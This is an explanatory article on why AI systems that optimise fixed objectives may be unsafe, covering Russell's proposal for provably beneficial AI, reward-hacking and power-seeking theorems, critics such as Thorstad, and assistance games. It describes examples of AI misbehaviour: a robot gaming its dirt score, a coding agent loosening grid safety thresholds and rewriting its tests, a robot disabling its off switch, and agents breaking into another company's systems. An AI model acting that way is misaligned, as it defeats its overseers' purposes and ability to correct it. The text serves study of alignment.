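# Why AI that optimises a fixed objective may be unsafe, and the proposal for provably beneficial AI

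## What it means to give a machine an objective

In artificial intelligence (AI), an objective is what people build or train a system to achieve, written as a goal, a cost or a reward. For most of the field's history, researchers have supplied an objective and then looked for better ways to achieve it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the standard model. He argues that it becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people cannot write down everything they care about. He proposes to replace it with machines that serve human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Some of his critics would keep stated objectives and repair them as faults appear. Others think preferences are the wrong target, or doubt that training gives a machine the stated objective. Russell and his critics share a vocabulary,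 drawn mostly from the theory of rational choice, that can be explained using a very simple machine.

### A robot that earns points for dirt

An agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, whether or not it acts on anybody's behalf. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter in the first edition of what became the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, applies the word to people, robots, programs and even a clock. To judge how well an agent is doing, an outside observer has to choose a standard, which Russell and Norvig call a performance measure. For a robot that vacuums a dirty floor, the first measure they consider is the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift.

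Suppose, then, that the robot earns one point for each unit of dirt it collects. That rule is a reward function: it gives a number to each state or action, and engineers train the robot to make the total over time as large as possible. The usual total is

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots$$

where $r_t$ is the number of points at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later points count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a unit of dirt ten steps away is worth about 0.35 of a point now.

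The robot does not know where the dirt is. It starts with a prior belief, meaning a set of probabilities for how things stand before any new evidence comes in. Say it has time for one room. The hall certainly holds 5 units. The kitchen holds 10 units with probability 0.6, and otherwise none. Each outcome $s$ has a utility $U(s)$, a number that is higher for better outcomes (here it is just the points), and the expected utility of an action $a$ is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

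$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(s)$$

The kitchen has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the hall 5, so a rational robot goes to the kitchen. The choice is rational even if the robot finds nothing there. Russell and Norvig illustrate this with a pedestrian who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and is killed by a cargo door that fell off a passing airliner. Crossing was still rational, because rationality depends on expected success given the evidence, and nobody could have foreseen the door.

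Suppose a dust sensor at the kitchen entrance reads "dirty" 80% of the time when the kitchen is dirty and "clean" 90% of the time when it is clean. After a "clean" reading, Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability on new evidence) lowers the chance of a dirty kitchen from 0.6 to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.36) = 0.25. The kitchen's expected utility drops to 2.5, and the hall becomes the better choice. A "dirty" reading raises the chance to about 0.92. A robot that checks the sensor before choosing a room has an expected score of 7.2 points, 1.2 more than a robot that goes straight to the kitchen. The textbook treats such checking as part of rationality. An ideal agent looks before it steps into the road because looking raises its expected performance.

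The sensor changed the robot's belief about the kitchen, but no sensor, however good, could change the rule that a unit of dirt is worth one point. The objective is fixed in this sense. The robot can be uncertain about the dirt, the rooms and the effects of its actions, but its design does not allow it to be uncertain about what counts as success.

Russell and Norvig warned in a footnote that a clever agent would get a good score on the dirt measure by bringing in a load of dirt each morning and quickly cleaning it up. The two rooms hold at most 15 units of dirt between them. If the robot can empty a 5-unit bin onto the carpet and vacuum it up again twenty times in a shift, it earns 100 points, so a robot that maximises expected utility will do exactly that. Its reasoning is correct, but its objective rewards the weight of dirt collected, which was easier to measure than the clean floor the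 owner wanted.

A proxy objective is the one people actually give the machine, such as points for dirt, in place of what they want. Misspecification is a difference between the two, and reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats its purpose, as the bin-emptying robot does. Teachers still use the example. Slides from spring 2026 for Drake University's *CS143*, an introductory AI course, show two scoring rules. One gives a point for each square cleaned, while the other gives a point per clean square at each time step and subtracts a point per move. Under the second rule, the robot forgoes points for as long as spilled dirt lies there. This makes it a better proxy, but it still ignores noise and electricity, which Russell and Norvig thought a more sophisticated measure would count.

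In Russell's writing, the proxy stands in for the person's preferences. He uses the word broadly, to mean a ranking of possible futures, all things considered, so it covers the carpet, the electricity bill, the sleeping baby and anything else the owner would care about if it came up. When the ranking is consistent enough, a utility function can represent it, with higher numbers for the futures the person ranks higher.

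### The same form in several fields

The idea that intelligence means choosing good means to a given end is much older than computers. Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld accounted for uncertainty by proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome, and in 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed maximising utility instead of money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory its axioms in 1944. People in neighbouring fields were already using the theory when AI researchers adopted it soon afterwards as their working definition of intelligence.

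| Field | What people supply | What the method looks for | In the case of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal search | A goal and a cost for each action | The cheapest sequence of actions that reaches the goal | The shortest route over every dirty square |
| Reinforcement learning | A reward function and a discount factor | The policy (rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected total reward | A way of moving, learned by trial and error, that collects the most dirt |
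| Control theory | A cost for error and effort | The control rule with the lowest cost | Motor commands that hold a steady speed on little battery |
| Economics | A utility function, or profit | The choice with the highest expected utility or profit | A cleaning firm's decision on how many robots to run |

Minimising a cost is the same as maximising its negative, so the aim in each row is to choose whatever makes some expected total as large as possible. The rows differ in what information the method starts with and how it searches. In goal search the effects of actions are usually certain, while in reinforcement learning the machine may have to discover them. But in every row the objective comes from outside the machine. Russell's slides for a 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, list AI, economics, statistics, operations research and control theory as fields that all make this assumption.

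The standard model describes how people design and judge a machine, but it does not imply that the machine contains a statement of its goal. Russell and Norvig explained in 1995 that observers apply the performance measure from outside, and that an agent can do very well by it without representing it. Their example is a calculator's square-root function, which runs a short loop of arithmetic and stops when the answer is accurate enough. The loop contains no information about why a user would want a square root. This gap between how people judge a program and what the program represents hardly matters when someone writes the program by hand, but it matters much more when training produces the program and nobody can simply read off what it does.

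According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell told a summit in India that researchers pursued rational behaviour, as the standard model describes, from the late 1950s until about 2020. They then found a different route, imitating people by training on vast amounts of what they have written and said. The imitation stage does have a fixed mathematical objective, which is to minimise a penalty for giving low probability to the word that actually came next in the text. But that objective concerns predicting text and doesn't specify any result for the finished system to bring about in the world. A large language model fresh from this stage therefore fits the standard model awkwardly, at least if one pictures the robot and its points.

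### Rewards that come from people's ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) reintroduces a reward. Developers start with a language model that has already learned to continue text and have it produce two or more answers to the same request. People mark which answer is better. The developers use many such comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, which gives each answer a score $r$. They commonly model the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B as $1/(1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))})$, so a one-point lead corresponds to about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the raters' choices. In the reinforcement learning step, developers adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The raters' choices therefore determine the reward function, whereas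 the vacuum robot's designer wrote one down. But the reward function typically stays fixed during this last step while the language model changes to score better on it. Developers can gather new ratings and repeat the process, which changes the objective between rounds. In *TI pioneer*, a 2026 interview with ERR Novaator, the Estonian public broadcaster's science site, Russell says this later training aims to get a model to answer helpfully and politely, and then, with feedback from humans or other AI systems, to refuse certain questions altogether.

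Whether RLHF counts as the standard model thus depends partly on which part of the process one looks at. People never write the objective down, and the machine does receive information about what they want. But that information arrives in batches, and between batches the system optimises a fixed score. The score is a proxy for the raters' judgement, which is itself a proxy for what people want.

### From Turing to the textbook

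The earliest warnings concerned machines' ability more than their objectives. In 1951 Alan Turing said that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do, in a passage that Russell reproduces on his slides. Turing thought that humans as a species should feel greatly humbled even if they kept such machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments. Elsewhere that year he said that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, and pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, but he didn't mention a badly chosen goal in either passage.

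The mathematician Norbert Wiener supplied that part. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began from programs that learned to play checkers and could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He drew two lessons. Machines can go beyond their designers, and they can do it faster than the designers can follow. To stop a machine in time, people need to know that something is going wrong, and if it works through its data at a pace they cannot match, they may learn this too late. His examples were a bottle factory with a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt under a stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier, and a machine that learns military strategy from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, Wiener wrote,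 such a machine may well win on points at the cost of national survival. Russell's slides quote the sentence for which people now remember the article. Its point is that anyone who uses a machine they have no effective way of stopping or correcting should first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" matches what they actually want. (King Midas appears on the same slide.)

The machine in the bottle factory does damage because it is fast and takes its objective literally. Stephen Omohundro gave a reason to expect resistance as well. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. Such aims are called instrumental goals. They are central to Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that machines far more capable than people could be catastrophic.

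Russell took up the problem as a research question for mainstream AI. In 2014 he began to use the term "value alignment" for the task of making a machine's objective agree with what people value. In 2016 he and colleagues founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. His slides give its purpose as reorienting AI research in general "towards provably beneficial systems". In a 2017 talk he outlined a method, which was to define a formal problem, assume a machine that solves it arbitrarily well, prove that the human is better off with the machine than without it, and then make the assumptions gradually more realistic. He also complained in that talk that AI researchers had treated safety as an extra, whereas a civil engineer says "I design bridges" and sees no need to add that they do not fall down.

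*Human Compatible*, Russell's book for general readers, followed in 2019 and set out three principles for the redesign. The next year, the fourth edition of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence* generalised the definition of an AI system so that the agent may be uncertain about the true objectives of the people it acts for, according to Pearson's page for the book. The page also lists new sections on privacy, fairness, the future of work and safe AI. The textbook is used at more than 1,500 universities in 135 countries, according to Hindustan Times.

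ERR Novaator asked Russell in 2026 whether he regretted not building safety and ethics into the book by, say, 2010. He moved the date back to 1994, when he says the first edition appeared (the copyright line has 1995). He could not remember a computer science textbook with an ethics chapter, and no lecturer had mentioned ethics during his doctorate. Computer scientists, he said, probably thought that what happened on a screen could not kill or imprison anybody. He said the first edition usefully brought earlier AI work together under the idea of an agent, but he overlooked the assumption he now calls the standard model, that the agent must maximise some performance measure. In route-finding the measure is whether the path is the shortest one to the destination, in games it is winning, and in robotics it might be whether the machine has picked up the cup. The assumption suited the research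 of the time, but he said it fails in the real world because people cannot put everything that matters into one measure. He added that the first edition had already contained examples of the problem, and began to describe an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner, presumably the one in the footnote.

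## The argument that a fixed objective becomes dangerous

People cannot put everything that matters into one measure, but that alone does not show that machines will do serious harm. Schools and hospitals run on incomplete measures and mostly get by. Russell's case against the standard model needs some further steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. An objective that people write for a machine in the real world almost always leaves out something they care about.
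2. A capable optimiser pushes whatever the objective leaves out to an extreme value, if doing so raises its score at all.
3. The machine also scores better when nobody interrupts it, so it gains from resisting correction.
4. The harm from an incomplete objective therefore grows with the capability of the machine that pursues it.

Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine does not have to become conscious or develop its own goals. He adds that people given three wishes by a genie always use the third to undo the first two. That is possible only if the genie still takes orders, and the third premise is a reason to doubt that a machine would.

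### Do objectives always leave something out?

King Midas is the usual illustration. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the wish as an incomplete account of what he wanted. But Midas overlooked something obvious, and a careful engineer would presumably remember food. The better reasons to expect an incomplete objective are that some things people value are hard to measure, designers make mistakes, and a full specification takes more effort than anyone will put in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that economists have long found the same faults in contracts, which routinely fail to cover every situation.

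The premise has exceptions. The rules of chess define winning completely, and Russell accepts the standard model as a special case, for tasks where people can state every objective relevant to what the machine can affect. The more a machine can affect, the more objectives people may have to state. A program that only draws a route on a map may need no objective beyond the shortest path. If the same program controlled the traffic lights, it could shorten one driver's trip by delaying an ambulance.

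The philosopher David Thorstad instead doubts whether the omissions will be large enough to matter. In *Human Compatible*, Russell imagines a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible, which gives every living person tumours in order to run its trials. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that rewards could go badly wrong like this if people had to code goals by hand as simple instructions. But he argues that language models already understand ordinary morality well enough to fill in what an instruction omits. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would consider the tumour plan if given the cancer goal. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

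That exchange suggests that a system can pick up the missing considerations from its training data. It is weaker evidence of what a system will do when its training rewards a score that ignores them, and in July 2026 AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into another company's systems. Thorstad's reply also supports part of Russell's point, because a machine that interprets an instruction according to what people would want is no longer simply maximising the objective they stated.

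### What happens to the things left out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state the second premise precisely in a model. A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that a person cares about. The person's utility $U(s)$ increases whenever any attribute increases. The attributes compete for shared resources, so a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also increases with every attribute. Each attribute $i$ has a minimum value $b_i$.

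The person can change the world only through a robot. They give it a proxy utility function that depends on only $J$ of the $L$ attributes. The robot then moves the world through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go, or keeps raising it forever if the proxy has no upper limit. The model does not assume that the robot is hostile or careless.

If this process converges, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts, and get a higher score, so the process would not have converged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and note that it may not even be bad, depending on what the lowest value is like.

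Suppose, for example, that two attributes, $x$ and $y$, share 10 units of a resource, so that $x + y = 10$, and that $x$ starts at 2. The person's utility is $\ln x + \ln y$, but the proxy counts only $x$.

| $x$ (the proxy) | $y$ | Utility, $\ln x + \ln y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | about 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | about −4.6 |

Between 2 and 5 the robot does what the person would want, and anybody checking would see the proxy and the person's satisfaction rise together. After 5 the proxy keeps rising but satisfaction falls, and by 8 it is back where it started. Moving from 9.9 to 9.999 raises the proxy by 1% and reduces the person's satisfaction by about ten times what they gained between 2 and 5. The fourth premise therefore needs a qualification. A robot too weak to get past 5 would be ideal, and harm grows with capability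 only beyond some point, which the person may not know in advance.

The collapse depends on several features of the example, each of which might not hold in practice. One is that every unit of $x$ comes out of $y$. If $x were a harvest and $y$ the soil, a robot that maximised harvests over many years would have to look after the soil even if nobody told it to. The model excludes such cases by assuming that $C$ rises with every attribute, so lowering one always allows another to increase.

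Returns also diminish. An extra unit of $x$ is worth about $1/x$, so when $x$ is 9 and $y$ is 1, the person would gain roughly nine times as much from a little more $y$ as from the same increase in $x$. If utility were $x + y$, every split would be worth 10 and the robot would do no harm.

Finally, $\ln y$ falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. If utility were $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ instead, it would start at 4.24, peak at 4.47 and end at 3.16, a real but bounded loss. If a law or a locked door kept $y$ at 1 or more, the logarithmic utility would stop falling at 2.20.

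Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives a general condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every utility level $u$, the set of feasible states worth at least $u$ is compact. Here this means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. They prove that the condition holds if and only if, for any incomplete proxy and any $u$, full optimisation of the proxy brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

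They also give a more intuitive condition that is sufficient. The sensitivity of an attribute is

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i}$$

or how much utility a little more of the resource buys when the robot spends it on attribute $i$. In the example it is $1/x$ for $x$ and $1/y$ for $y$. The set is compact if sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as an attribute grows, if utilities and costs simply add up across attributes, and if the marginal cost of each attribute stays above some positive number. Diminishing returns are common enough, so the condition isn't exotic. The phrase "arbitrarily low utility" is more of an idealisation, since real losses usually have some limit. For Russell's purposes the limit only has to be terrible.

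### Two remedies inside the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that either of two changes can make the robot useful again. One is to have the robot hold every omitted attribute at its present value. Then a gain on a suitably chosen proxy is a gain in utility, because no omitted attribute has changed. In the example this makes the robot safe but idle, since all 10 units are in use and $x$ cannot rise unless $y$ falls. The robot could act if the proxy also counted a third attribute that it could trade against $x$. They acknowledge that this change is difficult in practice, because the robot must avoid disturbing many things that nobody has listed for it.

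The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy. At regular intervals the person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, changes it or switches the robot off. Between two checks, a robot might destroy a great deal of $y$ for a tiny increase in $x$, so the largest gain in utility the person can guarantee is zero, by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which sacrifices omitted attributes only as far as its gains on the proxy require. The person should then put the $J$ most sensitive attributes into the proxy. Near the current state, any change that raises this proxy also raises utility, and the person chooses the proxy again before the robot leaves this neighbourhood.

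In the example, the sensitivities at the start are 1/2 for $x$ and 1/8 for $y$, so the person asks for more $x$. They are equal when $x$ reaches 5, and the person should stop the robot there. This is possible if the robot raises $x$ by one unit a day and the person checks daily. A robot that raises $x$ from 2 to 9.9 between checks will have done the damage before the person can react, as Wiener's bottle factory did. The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, so speed is a danger separate from skill at optimising. It also requires that the robot not interfere with people's ability to change the proxy, a condition that the third premise puts in doubt.

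The two remedies work better together than either does alone. If the robot keeps the omitted attributes unchanged and the person keeps updating the proxy to include the most and the least sensitive attributes, the world converges on the person's best feasible state. This result requires the assumptions behind both remedies.

### How good would a proxy have to be?

Perhaps a proxy does not have to be complete, as long as raising it never lowers what people want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such proxies exist. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions, the true one and the proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

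$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy while being worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on this proxy and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, but the first is worth 1 to the owner and the second is worth 2.

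The first proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot may also clean a room with some probability, the proxy can rank two policies in the wrong order. For example, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while cleaning the attic 40% of the time and the kitchen always scores only 0.4 but is worth 1.4.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, if the robot can vary its probabilities slightly in every direction), two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all the policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because expected reward is linear in how often the robot takes each action in each state, so policies with equal reward lie on flat surfaces. Where the surfaces for two reward functions cross at an angle, some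 pair of policies gets opposite rankings. Restricting the set to nearly optimal policies does not help, because it still contains an open set.

With a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, a useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. Skalse and colleagues originally required only that two of the policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition, requiring that the policies' visit counts, meaning how often they take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. With only two policies, behaving differently is not enough, because if the true reward function prefers one of them, any proxy that distinguishes them either agrees completely or reverses the order.

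The impossibility result concerns the existence of a pair of policies, which training may never come across. For example, a policy that scores badly on the proxy for washing dishes but solves climate change makes the proxy hackable, but nobody needs to worry that a dishwashing robot will fail to choose it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that, as of 2022, developers had usually managed to avoid hacking with some care.

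In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a less strict definition. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward correlate. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. If the base policy in the example with $x$ and $y$ keeps $x$ at 2, hacking begins only once $x$ passes 8. This definition is closer to what people fear, although it does not by itself determine how large the loss will be.

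### From loss to catastrophe

Skalse and colleagues observed that nobody had rigorously shown that a slightly wrong reward leads to catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) attempt to show this in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They study objectives that reward outcomes regardless of how they come about. Such an objective lets a designer reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but it is dangerous because it allows any method.

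In the model, an outcome $o$ is a whole course of events, and $r^*(o)$ is its true value to the designer, on a scale from −1 to 1. The designer fixes a proxy $\hat r$ in advance, without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe using two baselines. An untrained robot falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. They call the value of the best such uninformed policy $V_0$. A superintelligent robot maximising a reward function unrelated to what anybody wants would rearrange the world into something that probably looks nothing like the present one. The best expected value of doing this is $\bar V$, with standard deviation $\bar\sigma$. In the cases they have in mind, both are near zero, while $V_0$ is well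 above zero. A result is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two baselines.

They then prove a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true reward, in bits:

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance, averaged over environments, that a fully informed agent could bring about the easiest outcome if it tried. The second factor is $a \log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$, with $a = V^\dagger$ and $b = \bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. This is roughly the amount of information needed to pick out one safe outcome. The factor $1/p$ appears because that outcome may turn out to be impossible, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

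Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, and it rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes. Designers could patch either fault once they knew of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible faults to list in advance. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

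The formula does not always give figures that large. With $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.01$ and $p$ at one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, which is no obstacle. To reach terabytes for each outcome, $b$ has to be a decimal that starts with trillions of zeros. This isn't absurd, since almost every random arrangement of pixels is static, not a picture. However, a short rule can exclude all the static at once, and the theorem does not allow for such rules because it assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an agent that learns that one blackout is bad can infer nothing about the next.

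Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups of equal value, and argue that the bound would still be enormous because a group may be about as hard to reach as a single outcome. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. Human preferences are full of regularities, and Thorstad argues that language models seem to have learned many of them, so the result depends heavily on the independence assumption.

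The same work contains a more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. However small the budget of information, there is some proxy and some limit on optimisation that together do better than $V_0$, provided that some of the best uninformed policies are better than others. The limit is a penalty for moving away from those policies, much like the penalty in RLHF for drifting from the original model. The theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

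The result also does not cover two common practices, which are continually updating the objective as the agent acts and training a system for a limited time before freezing it. Frozen systems are excluded because they are not explicitly optimising anything when people use them. Marklund and colleagues note that such systems might still behave as if they were, and leave open when they are safe.

### Why a machine might resist correction

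The third premise is that the machine might also resist people, although the loss in these models occurs even if it doesn't. Russell usually illustrates this with a robot sent to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. Suppose the robot gets 1 point if the coffee arrives, and is certain to succeed unless somebody presses its off switch, which has a 5% chance of happening. Leaving the switch alone gives an expected score of 0.95. If there is no penalty for disabling the switch, doing so raises the expected score to 1. A robot that maximises its expected score therefore disables the switch, even if it has no desire to survive.

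The designer can subtract half a point for touching the switch, and the robot will then leave it alone. But it might lock the kitchen door instead, and the designer would have to think of that as well. Each repair is one more item for the objective to include, which brings back the first premise. (A machine that is unsure of its objective may have a reason to leave the switch alone, and the off-switch game studies when it does.)

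Omohundro and Bostrom expected similar behaviour from machines with almost any goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned this into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose a machine can shut down now or carry on, and if it carries on it can settle in room A or room B. Its reward depends only on where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the three end states. Shutting down earns the most in two of them, and carrying on is better in the other four. With more rooms, carrying on is better in a larger share of cases.

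In general, they define the power of a state $s$ as

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

where $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest discounted total reward that a machine can get from $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average runs over possible reward functions. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for merely being in $s$ now, and the fraction keeps the number finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A state has high power if a machine there could do well at many different objectives.

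A state $s$ has at least as much power as another state $s'$ for most reward functions if renaming states can turn everything the machine could do from $s'$ into part of what it could do from $s$. Here "most" means that, for any reward function or probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of the ways to shuffle rewards among states favour $s$ as favour $s'$. A second theorem shows that moving towards the larger set of options is optimal for most reward functions in the same sense, provided that no other move leads to either set. These models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the machine can never leave, so shutdown offers the fewest options.

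Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, strengthened the result. The earlier theorem showed that avoiding shutdown was optimal for at least half of the shuffles in one small environment, and they raised this to at least three-quarters. They suggest that in Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

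### From the theorems to real machines

Turner and colleagues proved their result for optimal policies, which no training process is sure to find. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalise highly intelligent agents, and a separate chapter extends the theory to learned policies. Thorstad's objections would apply even to a perfect optimiser.

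He begins by distinguishing what would help an agent from what it will do. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. This is a good objection to the idea that all intelligent agents seek power. It is weaker against the machine in Russell's argument, which has a single objective, and moral constraints only if someone has included them.

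Thorstad also argues that the theorems show something different from what people conclude from them. They concern avoiding shutdown, and power in the sense of being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever those are. A machine that wanted to save the whales would seek power in this sense too. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humanity might even reduce a machine's options, since it would have fewer agents to deal with.

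Thorstad's most damaging objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the single off state with a large network of states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the same counting argument, entering the network is now optimal for most reward functions. If that were a sound prediction about real machines, developers could easily make them harmless. If it is not, presumably because one way of counting sheep is about as good as another, then the number of states is a poor guide to what a machine would do, and the argument that machines will avoid shutdown relied on that number.

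A defender could answer that real objectives distinguish between different states of the world, but seldom between two ways of counting sheep. That is plausible, but it makes a claim about which objectives machines will actually have, and the theorem is general because it makes no such claim. Thorstad makes the related point that a machine maximises its own reward function, so what it would do under a shuffled version tells people little about what it will do. The theorem's count would be informative if training picked objectives roughly at random, but developers choose rewards for a purpose, even if they don't always get the result they intended.

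These last objections do not apply to the coffee robot, because that argument does not depend on counting reward functions. It assumes that the machine actually maximises its expected score, that it can reach its off switch, and that interfering with the switch would raise that score overall. How far such a machine would go depends on what else might stop the coffee from arriving. If its objective contained nothing but coffee, the robot would take over the building even if doing so only raised the chance of delivery from 99% to 99.1%.

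## The proposed redesign: machines unsure of what people want

If people in the building shouted at the coffee robot to stop, their shouting could not change its objective. At most it would warn the robot that somebody was about to get in its way. Under Russell's proposed redesign, the robot would treat the shouting as evidence about what its objective is. He summarised the design in *Human Compatible* as three principles:

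1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, so it has no separate goal of preserving itself and does not pursue a stand-in such as clicks on a website. In one sense the objective is still fixed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the design its mathematical form. In that version, the robot always aims to maximise reward for the human, but its estimate of what the human would find rewarding changes.

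A machine that starts out uncertain about what people want can't treat an instruction as a complete statement of what somebody wants. It can infer from a request for coffee that the person would rather have coffee than not, other things being equal, but not that coffee matters more than everyone else in the building.

The principle about behaviour rules out having engineers write in people's preferences once and for all, and it rules out a machine that works out from its own theory what would be good for people. Russell counts almost anything people do as behaviour, including what they ask for, permit, build or leave alone. Interpreting behaviour correctly takes some knowledge of human failings. For example, someone who loses at chess has made a bad move, and a machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose.

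### The assistance game

An assistance game puts the three principles into a form that a computer can, at least in small cases, solve. Formally it is a list

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

in which $H$ stands for the human and $R$, when it is a superscript, for the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a small game about office supplies, which Russell also uses in *Human Compatible*. A paperclip is worth $t$ to the human and a staple is worth $1-t$, but only she knows $t$. She makes two items, then the machine makes a large batch, and the game ends.

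| Symbol | Meaning | In the paperclip game |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | States of the world | How many paperclips and staples she has, and whose turn it is |
| $A^H$ | The human's actions | Two paperclips, one of each, or two staples |
| $A^R$ | The machine's actions | 90 paperclips, 50 of each, or 90 staples |
| $T$ | Probabilities of the next state, given the present one and both actions | The new items join the pile |
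| $\Theta$ | Possible values of the hidden reward parameter $\theta$ | Every $t$ from 0 to 1 |
| $R$ | The reward that both players share, which depends on $\theta$ | $t$ for each paperclip and $1-t$ for each staple |
| $P_0$ | The prior: probabilities for the starting state and $\theta$ | An empty pile, with every $t$ equally likely |
| $\gamma$ | The discount factor | 1, so later items count in full |

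The game starts by drawing a state and a value of $\theta$ from $P_0$. The human sees $\theta$, but the machine does not. In the general game, both players then act at every step, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The machine's choices can depend on the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so it has to infer $\theta$ from what the human does. Teaching by the human and learning by the machine both raise the shared reward, so each player has a reason to do its part without being programmed to.

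### How two paperclips can teach a machine

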